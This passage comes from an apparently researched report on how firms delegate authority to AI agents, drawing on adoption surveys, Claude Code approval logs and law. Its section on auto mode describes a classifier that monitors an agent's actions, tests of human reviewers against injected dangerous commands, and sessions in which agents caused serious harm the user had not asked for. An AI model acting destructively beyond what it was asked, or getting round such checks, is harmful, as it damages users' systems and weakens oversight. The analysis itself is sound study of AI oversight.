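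People who keep a decision may also make poor use of the AI's advice. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, asked participants to judge whether statements were true. Participants saw an AI's estimate of the probability and could search for more information. If the AI puts the probability at x, somebody who simply follows it will be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. Let V(x) be the share of such statements that people classify correctly after seeing the estimate. The designer should then automate the decision whenever:

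max(x, 1 − x) > V(x)

For example, if the AI estimates a 95% chance that a statement is true, but people who see this estimate are right only 88% of the time, the AI should decide. If it estimates only a 55% chance, and people are right 70% of the time, a person should decide.

Agarwal and colleagues measured V(x) in one experiment and used it to predict the results of five arrangements in a second. Each prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the actual result. The best arrangement automated the cases in which the AI was confident and gave the rest to people. Showing people the AI's estimate for the remaining cases added almost nothing.

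When the AI was confident, people would often have done better just to follow it. They didn't, mainly because they relied too much on what they had found out themselves. They gave the AI's estimates about the right weight, so persuading them to trust it more would not have addressed the problem.

Participants also made less effort when the AI was confident, as Athey and colleagues' model predicts. This did little harm in this experiment, and hiding the AI's estimates would not have helped. Agarwal and colleagues mention a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua in which people were more accurate with a less precise AI, so the harm from reduced effort appears to depend on the setting.

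The AI in the experiments was GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. An August 2026 revision of the paper estimates that with the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol, the best arrangement would have a negligible advantage over full automation. It would still give people a substantial share of the statements, though a much smaller one than with GPT-4o. The estimate assumes that people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's.

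A company could use the same rule to decide which invoices an AI agent may pay on its own, but it would have to consider how much different mistakes cost. Paying a fraudulent invoice is far worse than delaying a genuine one by a day. If the agent's rare mistakes are expensive, the company might therefore send a payment to a clerk even when the agent is more likely than the clerk to be right.

### Stated intentions and behaviour

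The video experiment could overstate how much news of job losses slows adoption. Managers answered within minutes of watching a two-minute video, and their reactions may soon fade. A manager who plans to hold back may also find that her boss has already bought the software. Symbolic adoption could instead lead the experiment to understate the effect, because managers may report plans to use AI that they don't intend to carry out.

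The "AI employee" experiment recorded both managers' attitudes and their behaviour. In companies without AI agents on their org charts, about 90% of managers who reviewed the AI tool's drafts said they wanted to adopt AI tools for their work. Calling the AI an employee had no clear effect on managers' enthusiasm for adoption, whether or not their company had AI agents on its chart. In companies that did, however, the label coincided with worse checking, which a survey of attitudes alone would have missed.

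The laboratory studies observed real choices with money at stake, but the participants had no department to lose or boss to answer to. The founders could act on their answers, yet performance information changed their stated willingness to use AI alone by only about 4 points. The 515 startups responded more clearly to examples of companies that had reorganised. The two experiments measured different things, but founders may respond more to seeing where AI fits in a company than to hearing how well it performs.

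To connect intentions with behaviour, researchers could show the job-loss video to randomly chosen managers at one large company, then use its records to see which managers bought AI tools over the next six months. They could also use the company's logs to see which managers let the tools act without approval.

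## Surveys and usage records of how much authority AI agents have

Many firms already use AI, but it is harder to find out what they let it decide. Surveys cover whole economies, but most record only whether a firm uses AI, not who approves the results. Companies that supply AI agents can see approvals in their logs. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published some of this data, though it covers only Anthropic's own products and mostly concerns programming.

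### What American firms told the Census Bureau

Between November 2025 and February 2026, the US Census Bureau added detailed questions about AI to a regular survey of about 1.2 million businesses. About 117,000 responded, or roughly one in ten. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18% of firms had used AI in a business function in the previous two weeks.

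Of these firms, 57% used AI in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing, and 66% used it only to assist people with tasks. Among the firms that had replaced some tasks with AI, 71% had replaced only a small number. Only 2% of firms had cut jobs because of AI. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 2.3% said AI had increased their employment, and that the answers had been much the same two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI.

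These answers are weak evidence of how much authority AI agents have. If a clerk signs whatever payment list an AI agent prepares, her firm could truthfully report that AI only assists her. Another firm could report that AI has replaced the task of sorting invoices, even though a person still makes every decision about paying them.

Firms surveyed in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* were more likely to report job cuts if they used AI in more business functions or had invested more in using it. After allowing for those differences, the number of tasks for which workers used AI had no significant link to job cuts. This is what one would expect if staffing changes come mainly from reorganisation, since workers can use a chatbot to write emails without anyone reorganising the department. But these are correlations, and firms already planning to cut staff may have invested more in AI.

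AI use has grown since then. The Census Bureau's figure stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026 and reached 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the official data by the consultancy Kent Applied. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) averaged the six most recent surveys and found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.3% of those with one to four.

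The October figure is the last before the question changed again. Since 19 October 2026, because of an executive order, the survey has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. International Business Times UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that 13.9% of businesses then said they didn't know whether they used it, up from 10 or 11% in late 2025. Nobody has established that the new wording caused the rise, but the change in wording makes later figures harder to compare with earlier ones.

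Firms have become fairly good at predicting their own AI use. According to a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper described by TechInformed, just over 20% of businesses in late 2025 expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026. In 2023, businesses expected AI use to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%.

### Why executives report much higher use

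*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, found that 69% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026. An October 2026 revision of the paper puts the share at 78%, according to Orrell (2026) in *THE DAILY SCRAPE*.

More than 90% of the executives said AI had not affected employment at their firm over the past three years, and 89% said it had not affected productivity, measured as sales per employee. Most used AI themselves, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three years, while American employees who answered the same questions expected employment at their firms to rise by 0.5%.

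Sales per employee can miss productivity gains from AI. If AI saved a clerk two hours a week and she spent them on work that had been piling up, sales would stay the same. Executives may also misjudge the gains. In a separate survey of nearly 750 executives, *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found that executives perceived larger productivity gains than were measured, probably because revenue takes time to catch up.

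*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) examines why surveys disagree so much about adoption. The American part of the executive survey widens the gap further, with a figure of about 78%.

| What the survey counted in late 2025 or early 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| US firms using AI (Census Bureau) | 18% |
| The same firms, weighted by number of employees | 32% |
| US workers using generative AI at work (survey of individuals) | 41% |
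| Firms using AI in four countries (executive survey) | 69% |
| US firms using AI, weighted by number of employees (executive survey) | 78% |

One reason is that the surveys reach firms of different sizes. About 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, as did about 90% of the firms that answered the Census Bureau's survey, but only 38% of those in the American executive survey.

Weighting firms by employment also makes a large difference. Suppose an economy has 95 small firms with ten employees each and five large ones with 500 each. If 14 of the small firms and four of the large ones use AI, then 18% of firms use it, but those firms employ 62% of all workers. A typical firm in this economy doesn't use AI, although a typical worker's employer does.

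Allen thinks differences in samples and weighting probably explain most of the gap. But weighting the Census Bureau's answers by employment raises the share only from 18% to 32%, which closes 14 of the 60 points between the Census figure and the American executives' 78%. Some of the remaining gap could reflect which firms chose to respond, since nine in ten of those the Census Bureau approached did not.

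Wording probably explains much of the remaining difference between the surveys. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". When it asked instead about "any of its business functions", the share saying yes rose from about 10% to about 18%. Reported AI use in manufacturing more than doubled, although factories probably changed little in those weeks. Allen suggests that Census respondents may still think the survey asks only about substantial use. An executive who knows that the marketing team sometimes writes advertisements with a chatbot may say no to the Census survey and yes to the other.

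The surveys' respondents also know different things. Executives should know about company-wide projects, but they may feel pressure to say that their firm uses AI. Employees may use it without telling anyone. The Census supplement found that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, more than the 18% that reported using it in a business function.

The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of the businesses in payment records from Ramp, a company that handles business spending, paid for an AI product or service in September 2026. Ramp's customers may be keener on new software than most firms, and the records don't show whether anybody uses the product.

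The Census figure of about a quarter is the best of these for judging how many businesses have adopted AI. The executive survey is a better guide to how many people work somewhere that uses AI at all. Neither measures how many firms let AI make decisions.

### Management practices and AI adoption in Britain

*More than just plug and play* (Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses an official British survey of firms' management practices in 2020 and their technology in 2023. In its main analysis of 1,292 firms, those with higher management scores in 2020 were more likely to be using AI in 2023. Among firms that had not yet adopted AI, the better-managed ones were more likely to plan to adopt it in 2024.

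Practices for monitoring performance, such as tracking targets and key indicators, predicted AI adoption best. Practices for continuous improvement and for managing employees were linked to it more weakly or not at all. This fits the findings from the Indian textile plants, where owners who received regular records delegated more to their managers. A firm that already counts late payments and duplicate invoices can tell fairly soon whether an AI agent has made things better or worse.

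Coyle and colleagues found that firms' management scores predicted their use of AI more strongly than their use of cloud computing, and didn't predict their use of robots, specialised equipment or specialised software. They use this to answer the objection that well-managed firms adopt every useful technology sooner. The link between management scores and AI use also remained when they compared AI users with similar firms that didn't use AI.

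This reply helps but is not decisive. Specialised software is an old technology, so most firms that could benefit from it may already have bought it by 2020, however well they were managed. Many service firms have no use for robots. AI was new in 2023, and one would expect good managers to adopt a new technology earlier than others. Coyle and colleagues accept that AI's novelty may explain part of the result. A firm that monitors its operations closely may also be more likely to know, and therefore report, that its employees use AI.

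Among British firms with several sites, those that left product development to the individual sites were more likely to use AI, even when their management scores were similar. Coyle and colleagues suggest that the people closest to the work are better at spotting where AI would help. But the INSEAD startups had trouble finding such uses, even though their founders were close to all of the work. The British result concerns authority firms gave to people, so it doesn't show whether the same firms would give more authority to AI agents.

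The survey leaves out financial services, the public sector and firms with fewer than ten employees. It ended in early 2024, before AI agents were in wide use.

### Surveys that ask about AI agents

Most surveys about AI agents come from companies that sell them or advise on using them. One of the better ones is a 2025 survey of more than 2,000 respondents worldwide by MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group. MIT Sloan's *How to navigate the age of agentic AI* reports that more than a third of the companies were already deploying AI systems that can plan, act and learn autonomously, and another 44% planned to. Boston Consulting Group advises companies on AI, so it benefits if they believe their competitors are adopting it quickly.

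In a survey by McKinsey, another consultancy, 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion said they were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, *The state of AI in 2026*, 2026). Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%. About two in ten of all respondents were scaling up AI agents for programming.

These figures measure deployment, so they count a company whose AI agent only drafts payments the same as one whose agent pays suppliers by itself.

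A more useful survey would ask about particular decisions. For example, it could ask finance directors how large a payment an AI agent may make without approval, and what share of last month's payments were made that way. Many directors wouldn't know the answers offhand but could look them up in their accounting records. Repeating the questions each year would show whether firms were raising the limit or only giving AI agents more payments to prepare.

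### Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

Claude Code is an AI agent that writes, edits and runs computer code. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people used it in late 2025 and early 2026. At the time, users had to approve each action by default, but they could let Claude Code act without approval.

New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. Among users with about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. They also interrupted Claude Code more often while it was working:

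| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which Claude Code could act without approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupted it | 5% | About 9% |

A turn is the work Claude Code does between a user's instruction and the point where it stops. Anthropic interprets the figures as a change in how people supervise as they gain experience, with new users checking each step beforehand and experienced users letting Claude Code work and stepping in when something goes wrong. On the ladder of authority for invoices, this is a move from "acts after approval" to "acts unless stopped".

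The interruptions can't show whether experienced users supervise as well as new ones. Someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one without interrupting. Once Claude Code stops asking for approval, interrupting is the main way to object, so interruptions could rise even if people were catching fewer mistakes. Comparing the two kinds of supervision would require knowing how many of Claude Code's mistakes each group let through.

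The experienced users may also have been different from the start. The analysis covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so a person would have needed about five sessions a day to reach 750. Such heavy users may have been more willing to trust Claude Code in their first week, and people who disliked it may have stopped long before their 750th session. Following the same users over time would show how much each person changed.

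When people interrupted Claude Code, the most common reason, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. This is some evidence that users still had knowledge that Claude Code lacked. Claude Code also stopped on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic warns that it may not have been stopping at the right moments.

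Anthropic argues that people give its models less freedom than the models could handle. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of the models' uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. They grew steadily rather than jumping whenever a new model came out, which suggests that users' habits were changing as well as the models' abilities. But a small group of enthusiasts was delegating these longer jobs, and the median stretch hardly changed from about 45 seconds.

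The company sells subscriptions to Claude Code and charges other customers by usage, so it benefits commercially when people let its models do more. This is a reason to be more cautious about the claim that people should be delegating more, especially as the records don't show what would have happened if they had. It isn't a reason to reject the counts of approvals and interruptions, which the company can take straight from its logs.

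### Other companies' AI agents

Other companies build Anthropic's models into their own software through a connection called an API. Records of this use cover a wider range of AI agents but give a more limited view of them, because Anthropic doesn't know which actions belong to the same job. Anthropic studied a random sample of 998,481 "tool calls", which are single uses of a tool, such as reading a file or sending a message.

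| Feature of the tool calls | Share |
|---|---|
| At least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions | 80% |
| A person involved in some way | 73% |
| Software engineering | Nearly 50% |
| Apparently irreversible | 0.8% |

No field besides software engineering accounted for more than a few per cent of the calls, so the records are a poor guide to accounts payable or most other office work. Software engineers can often test new code and undo a bad change, whereas a company that has paid the wrong supplier may not get its money back.

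The 0.8% is a share of tool calls, and an AI agent makes many calls in one job. At that rate, an agent that made 125 calls would take one irreversible action on average. The sample also gives more weight to jobs with many steps. An agent that makes 100 small edits to a program counts 100 times as much as one that sends a single email to a customer. The share of jobs that include an irreversible action could therefore be much higher than 0.8%.

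People had some involvement in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of calls for the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users, who give agents more freedom, may also take on more complex tasks. Firms that give AI agents longer jobs can't assume that people will stay as involved as they are now.

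Claude classified the calls, and Anthropic couldn't check them all by hand because of its privacy rules. "A person involved" could mean anything from careful review to a single instruction at the start, so the 73% figure doesn't measure how often people keep real authority. The figure could also understate human involvement, because a customer's staff may check the results later, where Anthropic can't see it.

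### How automated approval became the default

Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in "auto mode" by default from 14 August 2026. In this mode a second AI model, the classifier, checks Claude Code's actions in place of the user. The classifier blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or outside the area where Claude Code is meant to work, and allows the rest. When an action is blocked, Claude Code looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions again.

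Anthropic's main argument was that people had largely stopped checking. Users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them.

Most of the actions were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. The contrast with plans is more informative. Users see plans less often than permission requests, and they know what they want a plan to accomplish. A permission request may concern one technical command among hundreds that day. Users seem to have kept real authority over the plan while, in Aghion and Tirole's term, rubber-stamping the steps. Still, rejecting a plan may only mean that the user preferred another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users caught errors.

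Many users were already avoiding permission requests. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. For these users, auto mode added a check where there had been little or none.

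To compare people with the classifier, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company. They worked on a coding task in an environment set up for the study. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would never really run. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The published figures are enough to work out how often the two agreed:

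| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked the command | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed the command | 6 | 110 |

Requiring both the testers and the classifier to approve each command would have stopped 943 of the dangerous ones, six more than the classifier stopped alone. A second check is most valuable when it catches what the first one misses, but the testers caught only about 5% of the 116 dangerous commands that got past the classifier.

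The testers' attention also faded. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, as Bainbridge's account of operators watching quiet displays would predict. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

The testers may have been less careful than people working on their own projects, because they had nothing to lose if the code was damaged. They didn't know what the study was measuring, but they knew somebody was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful. Managers in the "AI employee" experiment caught a larger share of errors, but they had been asked to look for them.

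More importantly, Anthropic's announcement doesn't include how often the classifier blocked harmless commands. This rate matters because a classifier that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones but be useless. The classifier blocked commands in about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto. That suggests false alarms are tolerable, but it doesn't show how many of those blocks were justified.

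Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where people approved the actions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These are shares of flagged sessions, so the rates for ordinary use should be far lower. Users had chosen the mode themselves, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work, so the experiment with paid testers is better evidence.

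All these comparisons come from Anthropic, which sells the product. It says that customers on business plans who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. It doesn't say that it assigned anyone to auto mode at random, and teams that choose it may already have been more productive. Anthropic has an interest in making auto mode look good, but also in making it safe, because it would lose customers if the classifier let through serious damage.

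### Enterprise customers

In August, Anthropic kept auto mode optional for customers on the Enterprise plan and those who use Claude Code through the API or a cloud provider, to give their administrators time to review the change. It planned to make auto mode the default for these customers within about a month.

That seems to have happened for Claude Code by late September. *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026), dated 28 September, describes auto mode as the default since version 2.1.283. Anthropic's current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, confirms that sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code start in auto mode from that version onwards. It limits the default to particular plans only for earlier versions. *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules* (Ganglani, 2026) also describes auto mode as the default on every plan by 23 November.

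Some enterprises may still start in another mode, because an administrator can choose a different default or turn auto mode off. In October, Anthropic updated its announcement to extend the change to most of its other Claude apps, and said that Enterprise administrators would get an email before auto mode became their organisation's default.

Defaults matter because many people never change them. A company that had bought Claude Code with manual approval, and whose administrator ignored the email, could go from using the agent to delegating decisions to it without any manager choosing to do so. OpenAI made the opposite choice with GPT‑6 Astra, which was off by default for large customers. The supplier's choice of default may therefore influence how much authority AI agents get, alongside the customer's own view of the risks.

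Under the new default, an organisation can still require approval for particular tools, and no mode automatically approves certain deletions unless the user has turned off that protection. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on. For most other actions, a person can intervene but doesn't have to give approval beforehand.

### Whether more code means more software

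Anthropic's figure of 25% more pull requests for users of auto mode doesn't establish that firms produce more software when they let AI agents do more of the programming, though one would expect them to. For one thing, developers who know their employer is counting pull requests can split one large change into two small ones.

A firm would also need to know how many changes it later had to undo. Suppose it always undoes 4% of them, and the monthly total rises from 1,000 to 1,250. The number undone then rises from 40 to 50, even though the share stays the same. This count also leaves out faults that nobody has found yet.

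Even good changes may not lead to more releases. Some may make each release better instead, and some may be code that nobody needed. Coding may also never have been the main thing holding releases back. A team still has to decide what to build, check that the parts work together, and agree that the product is ready. If people still do this work at their old pace, faster coding will mostly add to their backlog.

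A firm could check for such a queue by recording how long finished code waits for review and then for release. If the waits had grown since it introduced AI, the firm would gain more from changing how it reviews and releases software than from producing code faster. It might hire more reviewers or let an AI agent approve minor changes. If the waits had stayed the same, the extra code was probably going into larger releases or work the firm had dropped.

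## What the frictions predict about the speed and form of delegation

An AI agent should require fewer changes to the work around it than AT&T's automatic switches did, and a company that already rents accounting software may receive an agent in the next update. But someone has to turn it on, and that person may be a manager whose department would shrink if it were used.

| Why firms kept people on the work | What AI agents change |
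|---|---|
| The machine didn't pay | Weaker: there is little to install, and a small firm can pay for each use |
| Employees' interests differed from the owner's | Stronger for managers, because AI agents can take over decisions as well as routine tasks |
| Nobody had written the knowledge down | Weaker where messages and documents contain it, unchanged where people keep it to themselves |
| Automating had a political cost | Postponed, since a firm can start without dismissing anyone |
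| Other tasks had to change too | Bypassed at first, though the larger gains still require reorganising |

Lower costs will speed up adoption only if cost was what held firms back. In American factories it often was. For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the Census Bureau to ask plant managers what had prevented or delayed their use of AI in 2021. About 43% named cost, 28% the difficulty of finding a use for it, 12% a lack of expertise and 9% employees' attitudes. Only about 1% named uncertainty about regulations or standards. These answers concern older kinds of AI, such as systems that forecast sales or inspect products. Managers who feared for their own jobs also probably wouldn't have said so.

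Managers have some reason to be afraid. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Ewens and Giroud of more than 3,100 American public companies, which reduced their layers of management after adopting AI. Some of those companies may have been cutting management anyway and bought AI as part of the same effort, but the pattern would still worry a manager deciding whether to recommend an AI agent.

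An owner can also use AI agents to get around a reluctant manager. Fagan (2026) explains in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* that owners give managers discretion because nobody can write a rule for every event. For example, a purchasing manager who had to buy at a fixed price would miss a fall in the market. When a decision can be computed, the owner needs the manager less. Fagan adds that no company has yet eliminated managerial discretion, because circumstances change in ways nobody foresees. But an owner could at least give an AI agent 1,000 old invoices and compare its answers with what the company paid. The head of accounts payable would then find it harder to claim that the software isn't ready.

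### The case for slow diffusion

The best-known argument that AI will spread slowly comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, quotes their view that transformative effects will be "slow (on the timescale of decades)". Narayanan's slides in *AI as Normal Technology* divide the process into four stages: a new capability, a product that uses it, early adoption, and adaptation. In accounts payable, for example, a model becomes able to read invoices, and a software company builds it into an accounting program. Clerks then learn when to trust it, and eventually their employer changes who may approve a payment.

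Different things limit the speed of each stage, and a better model mainly helps with the first stage. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that the parts of a job AI can do are rarely the bottleneck, because earlier technology has already sped them up. The remaining parts often depend on regulation or on many people changing together. For example, American air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the costs of not modernising it are obvious.

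They also distinguish deployment from diffusion. A company can deploy a new feature to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but the feature has diffused only when people use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on a given day. Surveys can blur the same distinction. Most American doctors told the American Medical Association that they used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to about 12% in 2024.

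This argument doesn't depend on AI being weak. In a May post in *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor, Narayanan and three co-authors (2026) accepted that there was mounting evidence of AI agents working for very long periods on some tasks with little or no help. Narayanan and Kapoor had already written that a breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their view. That is consistent, but it means that only evidence about what firms do with AI, rather than what AI can do, can test the argument.

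### The case for fast diffusion

The example of the thinking models can also support the case for fast diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor report that use of these models rose dramatically once GPT-5 chose between quick and slow answers automatically. Users had ignored the feature for a year, yet most needed no training or persuasion to start using it. If software companies can make the use of AI agents automatic too, the third of the four stages may take much less time than it did for earlier technologies.

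AI may also do some of the work of integrating itself into a firm. In the past, a company that bought new software had to pay people to connect it to an old accounting system. An AI agent that can write code may be able to build the connection itself, read through past exceptions and draft instructions for handling them. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the main obstacles lie outside the AI system, so improving its design can't remove them. This is convincing for a licence or a union contract, but less so for a missing connection between two programs, which an agent could build even though it lies outside the AI system.

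An article by Microsoft describes another part of this work, which is telling today's AI where the data are and what standards apply, as one would tell a new employee on the first day. Companies are learning to write these things down once, as reusable instructions. The article responds to the business professor Ethan Mollick, who argued in The Economist that cautious IT departments and risk-averse procedures are the main thing holding companies back. Microsoft answers that permissions and records of what AI agents did allow a company to use more of them. Microsoft sells such systems and so has an interest in saying this, but the evidence from Indian textile plants and British firms also links good records to delegation and AI adoption.

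A third argument is that AI can spread even if old firms don't change, because new firms can replace them. A startup has no clerks to dismiss and no old process to protect. The speed of replacement depends on how quickly startups win customers. If new firms took 2% of an industry's sales from old ones each year, they would have a fifth of the market after ten years. Competition could also push old firms to change sooner, but where customers rarely switch or entrants need a licence, AI may take decades to spread this way.

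AI laboratories probably face the fewest obstacles to delegation. They build the AI agents, employ people who want to use them, and can change a product that doesn't suit their own work. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published two weeks before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, AI transforms the world within a few years. Scott Alexander, one of its authors, regards recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, as a central point of disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it would lead to superintelligence, but they accept that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if it happens. *Lab vs. Life* asks in its subtitle what follows if researchers can't develop such AI in an "ivory tower". If AI has to learn from real offices, slow adoption there would slow the laboratories too.

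The two sides disagree more about the whole economy than about some industries. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical reply, accepts that AI will spread slowly where safety is critical, but argues that it may still change human life more than any earlier technology. Both sides could be right about a hospital in 2030, but they would make different forecasts for accounts payable, where mistakes do little harm and few laws restrict the use of AI.

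### New firms and early losses

The argument about new firms is the easiest to check, because researchers have compared them with old ones. McElheran and colleagues found that American factories scoring one standard deviation higher on an index of AI use in 2021 produced about 1.3% less than similar factories with the same inputs. When they followed businesses from 2012 to 2017, those that took up more AI also lost about 2% in productivity.

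A third method, meant to isolate cause and effect, gave a loss of 44%. That estimate applies to the roughly 3% of factories that adopted AI because their managers saw no shortage of expertise. Some of those managers may have underestimated the difficulty. McElheran and colleagues don't regard 44% as typical, though all three methods point to losses.

The factories seem to have been reorganising. They held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and employed fewer people. Firms that were using AI in 2017 grew faster than other firms up to 2021 in sales, employment and output per worker. This comparison leaves out any firms that adopted AI and went out of business, so it makes early adoption look better than it was.

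Younger firms lost less productivity from AI, and the estimates imply that a brand-new firm gained. At older factories, roughly half of the loss came with abandoning management practices that had previously worked, such as tracking production targets and other indicators. A company would also need those practices to supervise an AI agent, so an old company might delegate more while losing its ability to see the results.

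*AI-Native Firms* studies startups built around AI from the beginning. They are smaller than other startups, with proportionally fewer managers, a 13% larger share of engineers, and hierarchies that are flatter by half a level of seniority. Investors value them about as highly as other startups, which implies a higher value per employee. With fewer managers, these firms have fewer people to approve an AI agent's decisions and fewer who would lose from delegating them. But the working paper attributes much of the difference to AI inside the products these firms sell. A company that sells an AI tool for lawyers may need few lawyers and still approve every supplier payment by hand.

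Older firms may catch up as they learn. Babina, He and Jiang (2026), in *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, found that investment in AI was associated with productivity growth in recent years but not over the previous decade. They trace the gains to firm-specific knowledge that staff build up by doing the work. A rival doesn't get that knowledge by buying the same AI agent, so firms that start late may stay behind for some time.

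### How approvals add up

Even a company that wants to delegate may take years if several people have to agree one after another. Suppose the heads of accounts payable, IT security, legal affairs, internal audit and finance must each agree, in turn, before an AI agent may pay invoices. Each considers the proposal once a quarter and has an even chance of agreeing each time. Each approval then takes two quarters on average, so all five take an average of ten quarters, or 30 months, even though nobody is especially obstructive.

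| Arrangement | Average delay |
|---|---|
| Five approvals, one after another | 30 months |
| The same, but the head of accounts payable agrees only one time in ten | 54 months |
| Five approvals, all considered at the same time | About 11 months |
| Four approvals, one after another | 24 months |
| On by default, with a 30% chance that an administrator turns it off and the company goes back to five approvals | 9 months |

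Removing one approver saves only six months. A new default saves much more because it replaces the whole sequence with a single chance to object. In 70% of companies there is no delay, and in the rest the administrator objects and the company goes back to the 30-month process. The probabilities are invented, but other probabilities would give a similar comparison as long as people are more likely to leave a setting alone than to agree to a proposal.

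Anthropic's new default in Claude Code gave many companies this kind of choice. With more changes like it, firms could quickly give more authority to AI agents in software they already use, while a proposal to buy a new AI agent for payments is still going through approvals.

### Which decisions firms delegate first

Whether a firm should stop approving a decision case by case depends on how much an approval costs and how much harm it prevents. Dropping the approval pays if:

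c > q × d × L

Here c is the cost of one approval, including any delay, and q is the share of the AI agent's decisions that are wrong. d is the share of those errors that the reviewer would catch, and L is the unrecoverable loss from an error.

Suppose human approval costs $2 per request and the reviewer catches half of the wrong payments and frauds. If 1% of payments on $400 invoices from a known supplier are wrong, and each wrong payment costs the firm $40 on average after it asks for its money back, approval prevents an average loss of 20 cents per invoice. The firm should let the AI agent pay these invoices without approval. If 0.2% of requests to change a supplier's bank details are fraudulent and each fraud costs $50,000, approval prevents an average loss of $50 per request and is well worth $2.

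So firms should first delegate decisions that they can reverse, because L is small. They should also start with decisions whose results they can check, since a firm that can't measure q can't tell whether the approval is worth keeping. Hiring doesn't meet either condition very well, but code usually meets both, which may be one reason why software engineering dominates Anthropic's records of AI agents.

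The same rule implies that a firm should drop approval when its reviewers have stopped looking, because d is then close to zero and approval prevents almost nothing. Many firms seem likely to keep it anyway. In a survey for the second quarter of 2026 by the accounting and consulting firm KPMG (2026), 52% of organisations said their main safeguard for AI agents over the next six to twelve months would be a person who validates outputs but doesn't oversee each action or decision. That person has formal authority over the result but may know little about how the agent reached it.

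A signature also shows who was responsible. A finance director may want a named person to have approved a $50,000 payment even if that person never catches an error. Firms will therefore probably keep requiring human sign-off after people no longer control the decisions.

### Law and responsibility

Courts have so far given companies little reason to think they can blame their software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told a customer he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, which the airline's policy didn't allow. He took the case to a small claims tribunal in British Columbia, where Air Canada argued that the chatbot was in effect responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the sum was small, but a company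 that lets an AI agent write to its suppliers should expect to be held to what the agent promises.

European law restricts the automation of some decisions even when a company is willing to pay. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them seriously, as the refusal of a loan does. A company might try to comply by having an employee sign whatever the software proposes. But in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The court considered who had real authority, in Aghion and Tirole's sense, as well as who signed.

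The EU's AI Act treats AI that selects job applicants as high-risk and requires its makers to design it so that people can understand, override and stop it. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment.

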